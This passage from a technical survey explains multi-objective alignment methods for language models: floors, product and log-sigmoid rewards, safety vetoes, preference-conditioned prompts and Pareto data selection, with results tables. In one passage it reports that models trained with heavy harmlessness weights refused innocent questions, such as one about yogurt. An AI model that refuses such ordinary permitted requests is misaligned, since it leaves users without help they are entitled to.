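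*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies floors using a fixed dataset of comparisons, without training reward models. For each pair of responses, its method, MOPO, needs a separate label for each aim showing which response is better. It measures success by the chance that a response beats one from the model that produced the data. A floor of 0.6 on harmlessness therefore requires responses to win at least 60% of harmlessness comparisons on average.

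Let p(y) be response y's chance of winning on the main aim and qₖ(y) its chance on secondary aim k. MOPO maximizes the average of p, with a KL penalty of strength τ, while keeping the average of each qₖ above its floor. For given multipliers, the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of y by a factor proportional to

exp((p(y) + Σₖ λₖqₖ(y)) / τ).

Suppose response A has a 70% chance of winning on helpfulness and 40% on harmlessness, while B has 50% and 80%. If helpfulness is the main aim and τ is 0.1, a multiplier of 0 raises A's probability relative to B's by a factor of 7.4, and a multiplier of 1 raises B's relative to A's by the same factor.

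Training repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the model's success on each secondary aim cautiously. A small dataset may make the model look better than it is, so MOPO gives extra weight to examples where it does badly, up to a set limit.
2. Raise an aim's multiplier if this estimate is below the floor, and lower it if the estimate is above.
3. Calculate the factor above for each response in the data, and fine-tune the model with that factor as the response's weight.
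4. At regular intervals, replace the starting model with a recent version of the trained model, and reset each floor to a fraction β of what that version achieved.

With the last step, the developer doesn't have to guess which floors are attainable, but the floors become relative. If β is 0.9 and the model only just meets its floor each time, three resets lower the floor to 73% of its original value. A developer who needs an absolute minimum would need to fix the floor instead.

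Agnihotri and colleagues tested MOPO with five open models on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summary data. They compared it with Rewards-in-Context, MODPO and PARM, which trains one preference-conditioned model for all aims. The table gives normalised helpfulness and harmlessness scores, averaged over five runs. MOPO's main aim was helpfulness, and the other methods' results are for the preference inputs that gave the highest rewards.

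| Model | Rewards-in-Context | PARM | MODPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1.5 | 0.23, 0.21 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.40, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41, 0.47 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.44, 0.41 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.43, 0.46 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.53, 0.51 |

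This table only partly supports the abstract's claim that MOPO's models Pareto-dominate the baselines, since they do so for three of the five models. On Mistral-7B, PARM was better on helpfulness and equal on harmlessness. When Agnihotri and colleagues added humour as a third aim on Zephyr-7B, MOPO scored higher than PARM on helpfulness (0.39 to 0.31) and humour (0.22 to 0.17) but lower on harmlessness (0.17 to 0.23). Standard deviations ranged from 0.01 to 0.06 in the two-aim comparison, so some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

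Another test used both a minimum and a maximum response length. The mean length stayed within the limits in every case, but a constraint on the average does not guarantee that each individual response stays within them.

They also argue that users rarely state weights, and that it is hard to say what "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" would mean. A target win rate is easier to interpret, but someone still has to choose it and decide which aim comes first. Each set of floors produces only one trade-off, so a developer who wants several must train with several sets.

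### Requiring every aim at once

When a harm is serious, a good average across responses may not be enough, and the developer may need a rule that applies to each response. The table compares three rules on invented scores between 0 and 1. The weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Weighted sum | Product | Safety of at least 0.8 |
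|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | No |
| General advice and safe alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.10 | Yes |

The weighted sum ranks the dangerous instructions first. The product ranks the general advice well ahead, and a floor on each response excludes the dangerous instructions. Raising the safety weight above 0.36 would also fix the order here. However, many learned rewards have no upper limit, so a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh a safety failure at any fixed weight.

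Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores does not fully veto the dangerous instructions, because they get the same product as the refusal. Only a safety score of exactly zero cancels all the credit for helpfulness, so the instructions would outscore the refusal if their safety score were 0.2.

OpenAI has used a product in practice. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method that the company incorporated into GPT-5. In its reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt is

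helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy scores 1 for safety, a severe violation scores 0, and a minor one falls in between. The helpfulness score also gives credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. Without that credit, a good refusal would earn almost as little as a dangerous answer.

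Yuan and colleagues compared this method with refusal training, which teaches a model either to comply fully or to refuse, by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers compared the two models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model also gave a third fewer clearly unsafe responses. However, automated graders found a small drop in safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

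These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them, because the experiment didn't test a weighted sum. The two versions also differed in their supervised fine-tuning, which taught the new model to choose between a direct answer, a partial but safe one, and a refusal with alternatives.

### The weak signal near zero

When the reward is the product of the helpfulness and safety scores, a low score on one leaves little reward for improving the other. If helpfulness is 0.8, raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the reward, but if helpfulness is 0.05, the same improvement adds only 0.005. If every response in a GRPO group scores zero for safety, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the rewards are only close to zero, dividing by their standard deviation can amplify noise.

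Multiplying rewards together also requires scores with a meaningful zero. Scaling one reward by ten doesn't change how the product ranks responses, but adding a constant to it can. Z-scores are therefore unsuitable, because two bad scores of −1 give the same product as two good scores of 1. With a weighted sum, scaling a reward can change the ranking, but adding a constant can't.

For learned scores without fixed limits, a developer can add log-sigmoids instead. The combined reward is

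Σᵢ log σ(rᵢ), where σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r).

The sum of log-sigmoid scores is the logarithm of a product of values between 0 and 1. Suppose one response gives dangerous instructions and scores 8 for helpfulness and −3 for safety, another gives general advice and scores 1 and 3, and a third refuses and scores −2 and 3. Plain sums of 5, 4 and 1 rank the dangerous instructions first. The log-sigmoid sums are −3.05, −0.36 and −2.18, which rank them last. Raising their helpfulness score from 8 to 80 would barely change their sum, because log σ(8) is already close to its upper limit of zero.

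The logarithm also restores the training signal for low scores, so training concentrates on the objectives on which a response scores poorly. The slope of log σ(r) is 1 − σ(r), which is 0.95 at a score of −3 and 0.0003 at a score of 8.

The developer still has to choose the zero point, for example by subtracting a reference response's score on each aim. Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(rᵢ) is then the probability that people prefer the new response to the reference on aim i.

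### Why a normalised safety score can be traded away

GDPO prevents a reward from outweighing safety just because it has a large spread, but it still adds safety to the other scores. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, a paper on agents that talk with simulated dementia patients. They argue that with GDPO, a conversation that scores 8 for its care goal but violates safety could receive a higher advantage than a safe one that scores 5.

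They don't measure how often this happens, but the arithmetic supports their claim. If only one conversation in a group of ten has a violation, that conversation needs a combined lead of more than 3.33 on the other four scores to beat a safe one. GDPO penalises failures less when they are common, so if five of the ten have violations, a lead of just over 2 is enough for a violating conversation to win.

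T²-GRPO uses a hard veto for safety. It ranks conversations on five measures of performance, each scaled from −1 to 1, and adds the results. Any conversation with a safety violation instead gets an advantage of −16, well below the lowest possible total of −5. Because training does not normalise this penalty, it still discourages violations when every conversation in the group has one. Under GDPO, the safety scores in such a group would all be zero.

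Song and colleagues tested the veto on 200 new scenarios, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the judge.

| Training | Care quality | Dialogue quality | Conversations with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with the veto | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| T²-GRPO without the veto | 0.82 | 0.83 | 6.8% |
| T²-GRPO | 0.82 | 0.83 | 2.1% |

On its own, the veto cut violations sharply but slightly lowered quality. Adding it to the full method, which also rewards each turn that calms the patient or reduces resistance, did not lower either measure of quality. The GDPO baseline gave all five of its scores equal weight, so a heavier weight on safety might have narrowed the gap. The veto did not eliminate violations, since it shapes training but doesn't block unsafe replies when the model is in use.

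### Choosing a rule

A conditioned reward suits a secondary aim that has little value unless the main one succeeds, if the developer can reliably check that success. A floor on the average suits aims such as length, where an occasional miss does little damage. A veto is the most direct choice for harms that are unacceptable in any single response, and a product of rewards works when safety is a matter of degree.

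Strict rules also make scoring errors more harmful. If a safety judge wrongly flags a good response, a weighted sum only lowers its reward, while a veto makes training strongly discourage it. The developer should therefore read a sample of vetoed responses before relying on the judge.

It also helps to measure how often the starting model earns a reward under the new rule. If only 1% of its responses meet the condition, about 85% of groups of 16 responses will contain none that do, and those groups provide no training signal for the conditioned aim. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples can raise the share of responses that meet the condition before reinforcement learning begins.

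## Telling the model which trade-off is wanted

Developers can specify the trade-off they want from a preference-conditioned model in several forms. The table shows what the model might receive for a user who weights harmlessness at 80% and helpfulness at 20%.

| Form of the preference | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Target scores | Harmlessness at the top of its range, helpfulness at 40% of its range |
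| Direction | (0.97, 0.24), an arrow of length one in the space of scores |
| Weights in the prompt | "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" |
| Weights in the parameters | Two added components of the network, scaled by 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Inferred weights | Only the prompt, from which a second network predicts the weights |

Target scores describe the response itself, so a model can learn to meet them by imitating responses that received those scores. Weights and directions only provide a way to compare responses, so training also has to find good responses.

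### Target scores

Rewards-in-Context teaches a model to follow target scores with supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues score every response in a dataset on each aim, round the normalised scores to one decimal place and append the scores to the prompt. The model then learns to write the response that goes with those scores. A refusal to answer the hunting question might follow harmlessness 2.1 and helpfulness −1.4, and a list of animals might follow −1.2 and 1.6. Poor responses are useful because the model also learns from them what a response with their scores looks like. A later stage adds responses that the model generates for high target scores.

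A user who expresses preferences as weights needs a rule to convert those weights into targets. Let zᵢ be the target for aim i as a fraction of its range, where 0 is the lowest score in the data and 1 the highest. The simplest rule sets each target equal to its weight, zᵢ = wᵢ. With two equally weighted aims, this sets both targets to 50%, even if the model could reach 70% on both.

Yang and colleagues instead choose the targets that maximize Σ wᵢzᵢ subject to a limit that stands for the conflict between the aims. In its basic form the limit is

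(Σ zᵢ^p)^(1/p) ≤ 1.

With two aims and p = 2, the allowed targets fill a quarter of a circle. The best point lies on its edge, in the direction of the weights:

zᵢ = wᵢ / √(Σ wⱼ²).

With p = ∞, the limit only stops each target from exceeding 1, so every aim with a positive weight gets its maximum, however the user divided the weights. Yang and colleagues adjusted this case by hand. With N aims, an aim gets its maximum if its weight wᵢ is at least 1/N, and a fraction N × wᵢ of its range otherwise.

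| Weights | Linear rule | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 50%, 50% | 71%, 71% | 100%, 100% |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 60%, 40% | 83%, 55% | 100%, 80% |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 80%, 20% | 97%, 24% | 100%, 40% |
| (1, 0) | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

In tests on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries, the rules for p = 2 and p = ∞ performed about equally well, and both beat the linear rule. Yang and colleagues used p = ∞ in their main experiments because it is simpler.

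The p = ∞ rule is open to the objection that it always sets the target for the favoured aim to its maximum. With two aims, every weight on harmlessness from 0.5 to 1 gives the same harmlessness target, and only the helpfulness target changes. With three aims, the rule can lose a user's preference between two of them. Weights of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) both become "maximum, maximum, minimum", although they rank the first two aims in opposite orders, whereas the p = 2 rule gives these two users different targets.

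All three rules can also set the target for a minor aim too low. Suppose the normalised helpfulness scores run from −3 to 3. A target at 40% of that range is −0.6, which is below the average score in the data. If the user asks how to boil an egg, a helpful answer does no harm, and a weighted sum would still reward the most helpful one, but this target tells the model to give a worse one. A weight of zero sets the target at the score of the least helpful response in the data, though the user may only have meant that helpfulness didn't matter much.

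In *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that users can request unreachable targets from SteerLM, a 2023 method that also puts ratings in the prompt. For example, a user might request a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with a helpfulness of 10 and a verbosity of 1. If no such summary exists, the model's behaviour is hard to predict. The p = ∞ rule sets a similar target whenever two conflicting aims have equal weights. Rewards-in-Context still produced good average scores with this rule, so unreachable targets may do less damage in practice than the objection suggests.

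Target scores are useful for properties that have a right amount, such as the length of an answer or the difficulty of its vocabulary, because a target can specify that amount directly and a weight cannot. Supervised fine-tuning also reduces the compute needed. In their own tests, Yang and colleagues needed 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for five MORLHF runs.

### Directions in the space of scores

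Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), by Wang and colleagues, represents a preference as a vector v of length one and scores each response by v · r. Weights of (0.8, 0.2) become the direction (0.97, 0.24). These are the same numbers as the p = 2 targets, but as a direction they make harmlessness count four times as much as helpfulness, whereas as targets they set the desired harmlessness at 97% of its range.

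Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which response has the highest weighted sum. A direction without negative entries therefore carries the same information as preference weights, and DPA is still a form of linear scalarization. (ParetoHqD uses directions differently, to select training examples that lie near them.)

DPA adds negative weights. Wang and colleagues worked with helpfulness and verbosity, two scores that tend to rise together. Suppose a long answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 90 for verbosity, and a short one scores 70 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness has the direction (1, 0), which favours the long answer by 80 to 70. The direction (0.8, −0.6), which penalises verbosity, favours the short answer by 32 to 10. A developer could get the same result by scoring brevity instead of verbosity and giving it a positive weight.

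To train the model, Wang and colleagues drew five directions for each prompt, ranging from pure helpfulness to an equal emphasis on helpfulness and brevity. The model wrote 16 responses for each direction, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one, with the direction written into the system prompt (the instructions that precede the user's message). They ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. One of the 16 responses always scores highest, so a direction can't be unreachable as a target can. But choosing a single response by a weighted sum still rules out compromises like the short, cautious list of animals.

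Wang and colleagues started from Mistral-7B and compared DPA with Zephyr-β, a DPO model built on the same supervised checkpoint. On 2,000 held-out prompts, DPA's front dominated both DPO and SteerLM. This comparison favoured DPA, because the reward model that produced the scores had also chosen DPA's training examples. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, DPA beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that their reward model and GPT-4-turbo rank answers differently.

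### Weights in the prompt

Multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO) puts the weights themselves in the prompt. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, train it by repeating these steps:

1. Draw a random set of weights, round them to one decimal place and write them before the prompt, next to the names of the aims.
2. Generate two responses and score each one on every aim. The reward models see only the original prompt.
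3. Label the response with the higher weighted sum as preferred.
4. Update the model on this pair with the DPO loss.

Suppose a refusal scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness, and a full answer scores 0.4 and 0.8. With 80% of the weight on harmlessness and 20% on helpfulness, the refusal scores higher overall, 0.78 to 0.48. With the weights swapped, the answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.42. Because the better response depends on the weights, training on both cases teaches the model to adjust its response to the weights it is given.

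Gupta and colleagues tested MO-ODPO with a version of PaLM 2 on HH-RLHF and Reddit summaries. Its Pareto front dominated those of Rewarded Soups, Rewards-in-Context and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt. It did not dominate a soup of two DPO experts, which scored higher on each single aim but gave worse compromises between them. MO-ODPO also beat all of these methods when a separate model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, judged the responses.

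Gupta and colleagues give the example of a prompt about using a fake identity to get a job as a bank teller. With helpfulness weighted at 80%, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning went on to describe how to fake a résumé. The model trained with MO-ODPO advised against the plan and listed the risks. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, however, that weights in a prompt can guide the outcome but not guarantee it.

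The DPO loss uses only the order of the two responses, so the method depends on its starting model. If that model refuses a question twice, changing the objective weights will rarely change which refusal ranks higher. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B by training a small set of added parameters, but the front stayed collapsed, with little improvement over four epochs (passes through the data). They attribute this to their setting, since Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer.

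### Weights in the parameters

Panacea, by Zhong and colleagues, builds the user's weights for the different aims into the network. It starts from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters fixed and adds a small trainable correction to each of many layers. The correction can be a sum of simple components, each multiplied by a number that sets its size. Panacea reserves a component for each aim and sets its size according to the user's weight for that aim.

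The preference then acts directly on every adapted layer, whereas a line at the start of a long prompt has to compete with all the text after it. Lee and colleagues consider this a difficulty on BeaverTails, where the prompts are longer than in HH-RLHF. However, each new preference requires changing the model's parameters. Gupta and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient when every query may come with different preference weights, even if only a few parameters change. Putting the preference weights in the prompt requires no change to the software that runs the model.

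### Weights inferred from the prompt

All the methods so far leave the choice of trade-off to a person. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that people often don't know how to balance honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness on, say, a sensitive political question. They train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt.

The training data come from ordinary human comparisons. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues take the response that people preferred, score it on every aim and convert the scores into weights:

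wₖ = exp(rₖ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ / τ).

The number τ controls how unequal the weights are. If the preferred response scores 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness and τ is 1, helpfulness gets 73% of the weight. The reasoning is that people chose this response because it struck a good balance for the prompt.

However, a high score on an aim doesn't show that the aim was important. A recipe may score very high for harmlessness because recipes are harmless, and the formula would give harmlessness a large weight. The result also depends on the arbitrary zero point of each learned reward. In the example, adding 2 to every harmlessness score would reduce the weight on helpfulness from 73% to 27%. Developers who use this formula therefore need to fix the zero points as well as the scales.

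Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four aims, including truthfulness and instruction-following, using either the predicted weights or fixed equal weights. Predicted weights raised the win rate from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. Some of the gain on Arena-Hard may reflect a weak baseline, because the model with equal weights did worse than plain supervised fine-tuning (48.5%). The strongest of the other methods reached 62.0%.

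They also prove a theorem in favour of adaptive weights, but it assumes that each prompt has a true set of optimal weights. The theorem can't establish whether the formula above finds those weights.

*Meta-Aligner* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) trains the weight network and the language model together. In each round, the network predicts weights, the language model generates responses under them, and the highest-scoring responses become training data. The weight network then learns from two signals. One pushes it towards weights that make those responses more probable, and the other towards weights calculated from the responses' scores with the same formula as above. Because the scores now come from the model's own responses, this method risks a feedback loop. A model that becomes more helpful earns higher helpfulness scores, which pull the predicted weights further towards helpfulness.

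The way the weights enter the model is also restrictive. Xu and colleagues convert them into a vector and add it to the network's final internal state, just before it scores each possible next token. Since the scoring is linear, the preference shifts a given token's score by the same amount at every point in the response. It can't, for instance, make "Sorry" more likely only at the start of an answer. Beyond this fixed shift, the preference can affect later words only through the words already chosen.

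Weights inferred from the prompt are a reasonable default for people who state no preference. But two people who type the same prompt get the same weights even if they want different answers, so using inferred weights alone brings back the problem of pooled judgements.

### A small set of ready policies

A developer can also offer a few finished models instead of taking numerical inputs, as Kim and colleagues do with their method, PALM. The method's tolerance, which is the largest loss in weighted sum allowed for any user, determines how many models are needed.

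Models A, B and C from the first section score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9) on harmlessness and helpfulness. If the developer keeps only A and C, users with equal weights lose the most, because their score drops from 0.60 to 0.55, or about 8%. Two models are therefore enough at a tolerance of 10%, but a tolerance of 5% requires all three.

With two models, a user who wants balance has to choose between a very cautious model and a very permissive one. But each model is fixed, so the developer can test it thoroughly before release, whereas a preference-conditioned model has too many possible preference inputs to check them all.

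### Which preferences to train on

Training a single model on many sets of weights requires deciding how often each set appears. MO-ODPO draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that sum to one. The symmetric form of this distribution has one parameter, α. At α = 1, every combination of weights is equally likely, while lower values favour extreme weights and higher values favour even ones. With two objectives, one of them gets at least 90% of the weight in 41% of draws at α = 0.5, 20% at α = 1 and 0.2% at α = 5.

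Gupta and colleagues found that the best value of α depends on the objectives. On helpfulness and harmlessness, their best value was 1.0, and a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but nothing in between. On summaries, their best value was 0.7, and a high α made the model produce much the same trade-off regardless of the weights.

Lee and colleagues saw the same dependence with a different model and training algorithm. On HH-RLHF, no fixed distribution suited both pairs of objectives. Of the three fixed settings, α = 5 was the best for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the Pareto front collapsed. Drawing more weights from the extremes restored the front.

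They explain the failure with an argument about averages. Suppose 10% of the sampled preferences are hard to serve. Model 1 has a weighted score of 1.2 on the easy preferences and 0.3 on the hard ones, while Model 2 scores 1.1 and 0.4. Training to maximise the average score favours Model 1, by 1.11 to 1.03, even though it serves the hard preferences worse. When the hard preferences make up less than half of the sample, a gain on the easy ones can outweigh an equal loss on the hard ones.

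### How MAESTRO chooses the weights

MAESTRO, a method Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, shifts the distribution of preferences during training toward those the model serves worst. The prompt begins with the weights in words, followed by a short description of each aim. Without the descriptions, the model covered less of the range of trade-offs at the extremes.

Training starts with every combination of weights equally likely and repeats these steps:

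1. Take eight prompts, draw weights for each from the current Dirichlet distribution and generate a response to each prompt.
2. On each aim, replace every response's score with a smoothed rank, which is the average of 1 / (1 + e^−(its score − another response's score)) over the other seven responses. The result lies between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate each response's weighted sum of ranks, R, using the weights in its own prompt.
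4. Shift the distribution towards weights that came with a below-average R.
5. Draw weights for 64 further prompts from the new distribution, and update the language model on them with PPO.

The Dirichlet distribution has a separate parameter αᵢ for each aim, so it can lean towards one aim as well as towards the middle or the extremes. Step 4 changes each parameter by

αᵢ ← αᵢ exp(−η gᵢ),

where η is a step size, 0.1 for two aims. The number gᵢ is the batch average of

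(R − average R) × (log wᵢ − expected log wᵢ).

If responses with an unusually high weight on aim i do badly, gᵢ is negative and αᵢ rises, so later draws give that aim more weight.

Suppose four of the eight responses have even weights and an R that is 0.1 below average. Of the other four, two have weights of (0.95, 0.05) and two have (0.05, 0.95), and all have an R that is 0.1 above average. Both parameters then rise by about 0.4%, which makes even weights slightly more common. These small changes add up over many batches if responses with even weights keep scoring below average.

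Lee and colleagues use a distribution rather than training only on the worst-served weights, because those weights can jump from one batch to the next. They also keep each αᵢ between 0.001 and 100 so that the distribution never shrinks to a single point.

The ranks affect only the choice of weights, where they stop a large-scale reward from dominating. Scaling each reward by its known range worked almost as well in tests, so the main benefit of ranks is that they don't require knowing the range in advance. The language model still trains on the raw weighted sum, so scale imbalance can still shift the trade-off it learns away from the one the user requested.

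Another weakness is that a low weighted score doesn't always mean poor training. With models A, B and C from the first section, the best available score is 0.9 for a user who cares only about harmlessness and 0.6 for one with equal weights. A model that already achieved the best score for both users would still score lower at equal weights, and MAESTRO would tend to keep training on those weights. Measuring the shortfall from the best available score would avoid this, but estimating that score would require the separate training runs that the method is meant to replace. Lee and colleagues describe their update as a heuristic and rely on experiments to support it.

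### What the experiments found

All the methods were trained on LLaMA-2-7B. The table gives the hypervolume of each method's results, averaged over five runs, and higher is better. The GPU hours are for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Bone Soups is a version of Rewarded Soups that trains its experts on mixtures of rewards.

| Method | GPU hours | Harmless–helpful | Humorous–helpful | Summary quality–faithfulness |
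|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.53 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.78 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.37 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 8.95 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

MAESTRO led clearly on both pairs of assistant aims. It only tied with Bone Soups on summaries, which is unsurprising because the two summary aims barely conflict. The Panacea result comes from a reimplementation, since Lee and colleagues had no code for it that would run in their set-up.

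Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the eleven separate MORLHF runs, which took 101.94 GPU hours. The match is impressive, but any improvement over the separate runs is a little suspicious, because a model trained for one set of weights can in principle do anything that a shared model of the same size does at those weights. Either the separate runs had not reached their best possible performance, or training on neighbouring preferences helped the shared model learn.

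Lee and colleagues then rescored the same responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO's front stayed ahead on both HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, while Rewards-in-Context's front collapsed. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce particular scores learns the quirks of the reward models that produced them, rather than the qualities those reward models are meant to measure. In their own tests, Gupta and colleagues found that Rewards-in-Context spread out across the trade-offs early in training but then stopped improving.

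The BeaverTails result is more reliable than the HH-RLHF result. On HH-RLHF, models with a high weight on harmlessness refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training had rewarded these refusals, but the new reward model penalised them, which lowered every method's scores.

The model also seems to have learned to follow preferences in general. It was trained on harmlessness and helpfulness but never on humour, yet it could trade humour against helpfulness when only the text before the prompt changed. Its range was four to five times that of the untrained starting model given the same text.

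The KL penalty may need adjusting for a shared model. Until the model learns to respond to the weights, each of two aims influences it at half strength on average, so a given penalty holds it back about twice as much as it would a single-aim expert. Lee and colleagues got better fronts after dividing the penalty by the number of aims. Those runs also allowed more total drift from the starting model, which may explain some of the improvement.

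### How much of the blame belongs to scalarization

MAESTRO optimizes the same raw weighted sum as MORLHF. In the comparison of sampling distributions, the reward, starting model and algorithm stayed the same, and changing how often each set of weights appeared was enough to restore a collapsed front. A researcher who had tried only α = 5 on humour and helpfulness might easily have concluded that weighted sums can't produce a range of trade-offs. This suggests that some of the failure blamed on scalarization is due to how preferences were chosen for training.

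The earlier objections about reward scale and the choice of single responses still apply. Lee and colleagues didn't train the same model with a Tchebycheff rule, which might have worked better. But a developer whose model doesn't respond to the preference weights can try two or three sampling distributions before replacing the objective, and each trial takes only one training run.

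## Choosing training data when good score combinations are rare

MAESTRO generates new responses throughout training, so it can adjust to a neglected preference, whereas the results of an offline method depend on which existing responses the developer uses. In HH-RLHF, most responses have middling scores for harmlessness and helpfulness, and few score high on both. Very low scores are also rare, but that matters less because few users ask for bad responses.

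### Why good combinations are scarce

Probability explains some of the scarcity. Suppose that scores on two aims are independent and each follows a normal distribution. About 2.3% of responses then score more than two standard deviations above average on a given aim, but only 0.05% do so on both, or about 83 responses in a dataset of 160,000. If the aims conflict and their scores have a correlation of −0.5, the expected number is less than one.

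The age of the responses adds to the problem, since the models that wrote them date from 2022 or earlier. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training language models, reports scores for HH-RLHF from a recent reward model. The responses that people had preferred averaged −4.23, and the rejected ones −8.41. Negative scores don't prove poor quality, because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, but the *Rufus-Air* team trained on the prompts alone and had their model write new responses. The team also had to filter the prompts, because training on the unfiltered set noticeably weakened other abilities, especially coding.

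### What a model learns from the whole dataset

Because supervised fine-tuning counts every example equally, a model that fitted HH-RLHF perfectly would reproduce the dataset's mix of responses. On the same prompts, its average scores would match the dataset's. If 1% of the examples were excellent, about 1% of the model's responses would be too.

Rewards-in-Context partly avoids this because its prompts include each response's scores, so middling responses need not affect what the model writes for high targets. However, few of its training examples have high targets. Yang and colleagues trained the model for 20,000 steps with eight examples each, about one pass through HH-RLHF. In the bell-curve example, only 83 of those 160,000 responses would be very good on both aims.

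Users with equal weights request responses that score high on both aims, because the method sets both of their targets to the maximum. Such responses are rare in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate from other combinations. Yang and colleagues found some reason for optimism in a test with a single aim, where asking for higher scores produced higher scores. With two conflicting aims, the model also has to learn how to combine them, and it has few examples to learn from. Repeating the rare examples many times would give them more influence, but the model might memorise them.

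### Rejection sampling in Rewards-in-Context

Yang and colleagues add better examples in a second stage of training:

1. Draw 20,000 prompts at random from the training set. For each prompt, set the target for one aim at random and the targets for all the others to the maximum.
2. Generate a response to each prompt with the partly trained model, and score it on every aim.
3. Discard any response that fails to exceed a threshold on at least one aim. The threshold for each aim is its 70th percentile, the score that 70% of samples don't exceed.
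4. Filter the original dataset by the same rule, and fine-tune the model on the combined data for 4,000 steps.

The filter in step 3, called multi-objective rejection sampling, is fairly lenient. If the scores are independent, 51% of samples pass, and only 18% of those exceed both thresholds, though that is twice the 9% before filtering. With three aims, 66% of samples would pass, so a developer who adds aims may want to raise the thresholds.

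The filter can also keep a lopsided response and discard a balanced one. If both thresholds are 0.6, it keeps a refusal that scores 0.9 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness but discards a cautious answer that scores 0.55 on both. This does limited harm in Rewards-in-Context because the prompt labels the refusal as unhelpful, but in ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such label, the model would learn to refuse.

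The first stage alone produced a reasonable front on HH-RLHF and the Reddit summaries. The extra rounds improved it but took a lot of computation. On HH-RLHF, the first stage needed 54 GPU hours, one extra round brought the total to 104, and a second brought it to 153.

### How ParetoHqD selects its data

ParetoHqD discards almost all of the dataset. Gu and colleagues were inspired by a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning on 1,000 hand-picked examples was enough for good general performance. To explain this result, the experimenters proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that alignment mainly teaches it which style of response to use. If so, a few excellent examples could be more useful than many ordinary ones.

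With two aims and 11 sets of weights, the method works as follows:

1. Score every prompt and response pair in the dataset on each aim.
2. Find the pairs that no other pair dominates. These form the first Pareto front of the data.
3. Set them aside and find the front among the remaining pairs. Repeat until the collection holds at least 550 pairs.
4. For each set of weights, draw a ray through the space of scores and take the 100 collected pairs nearest to it.
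5. Fine-tune a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on each set of 100. The 200 steps use eight examples each, so the model sees every example about 16 times.
6. Take the three models trained for harmlessness alone, helpfulness alone and an even balance. Have each one answer 10,000 random prompts, score the answers and collect the best by peeling off fronts again.
7. Fine-tune each of the 11 models further on the 50 new answers nearest to its ray.

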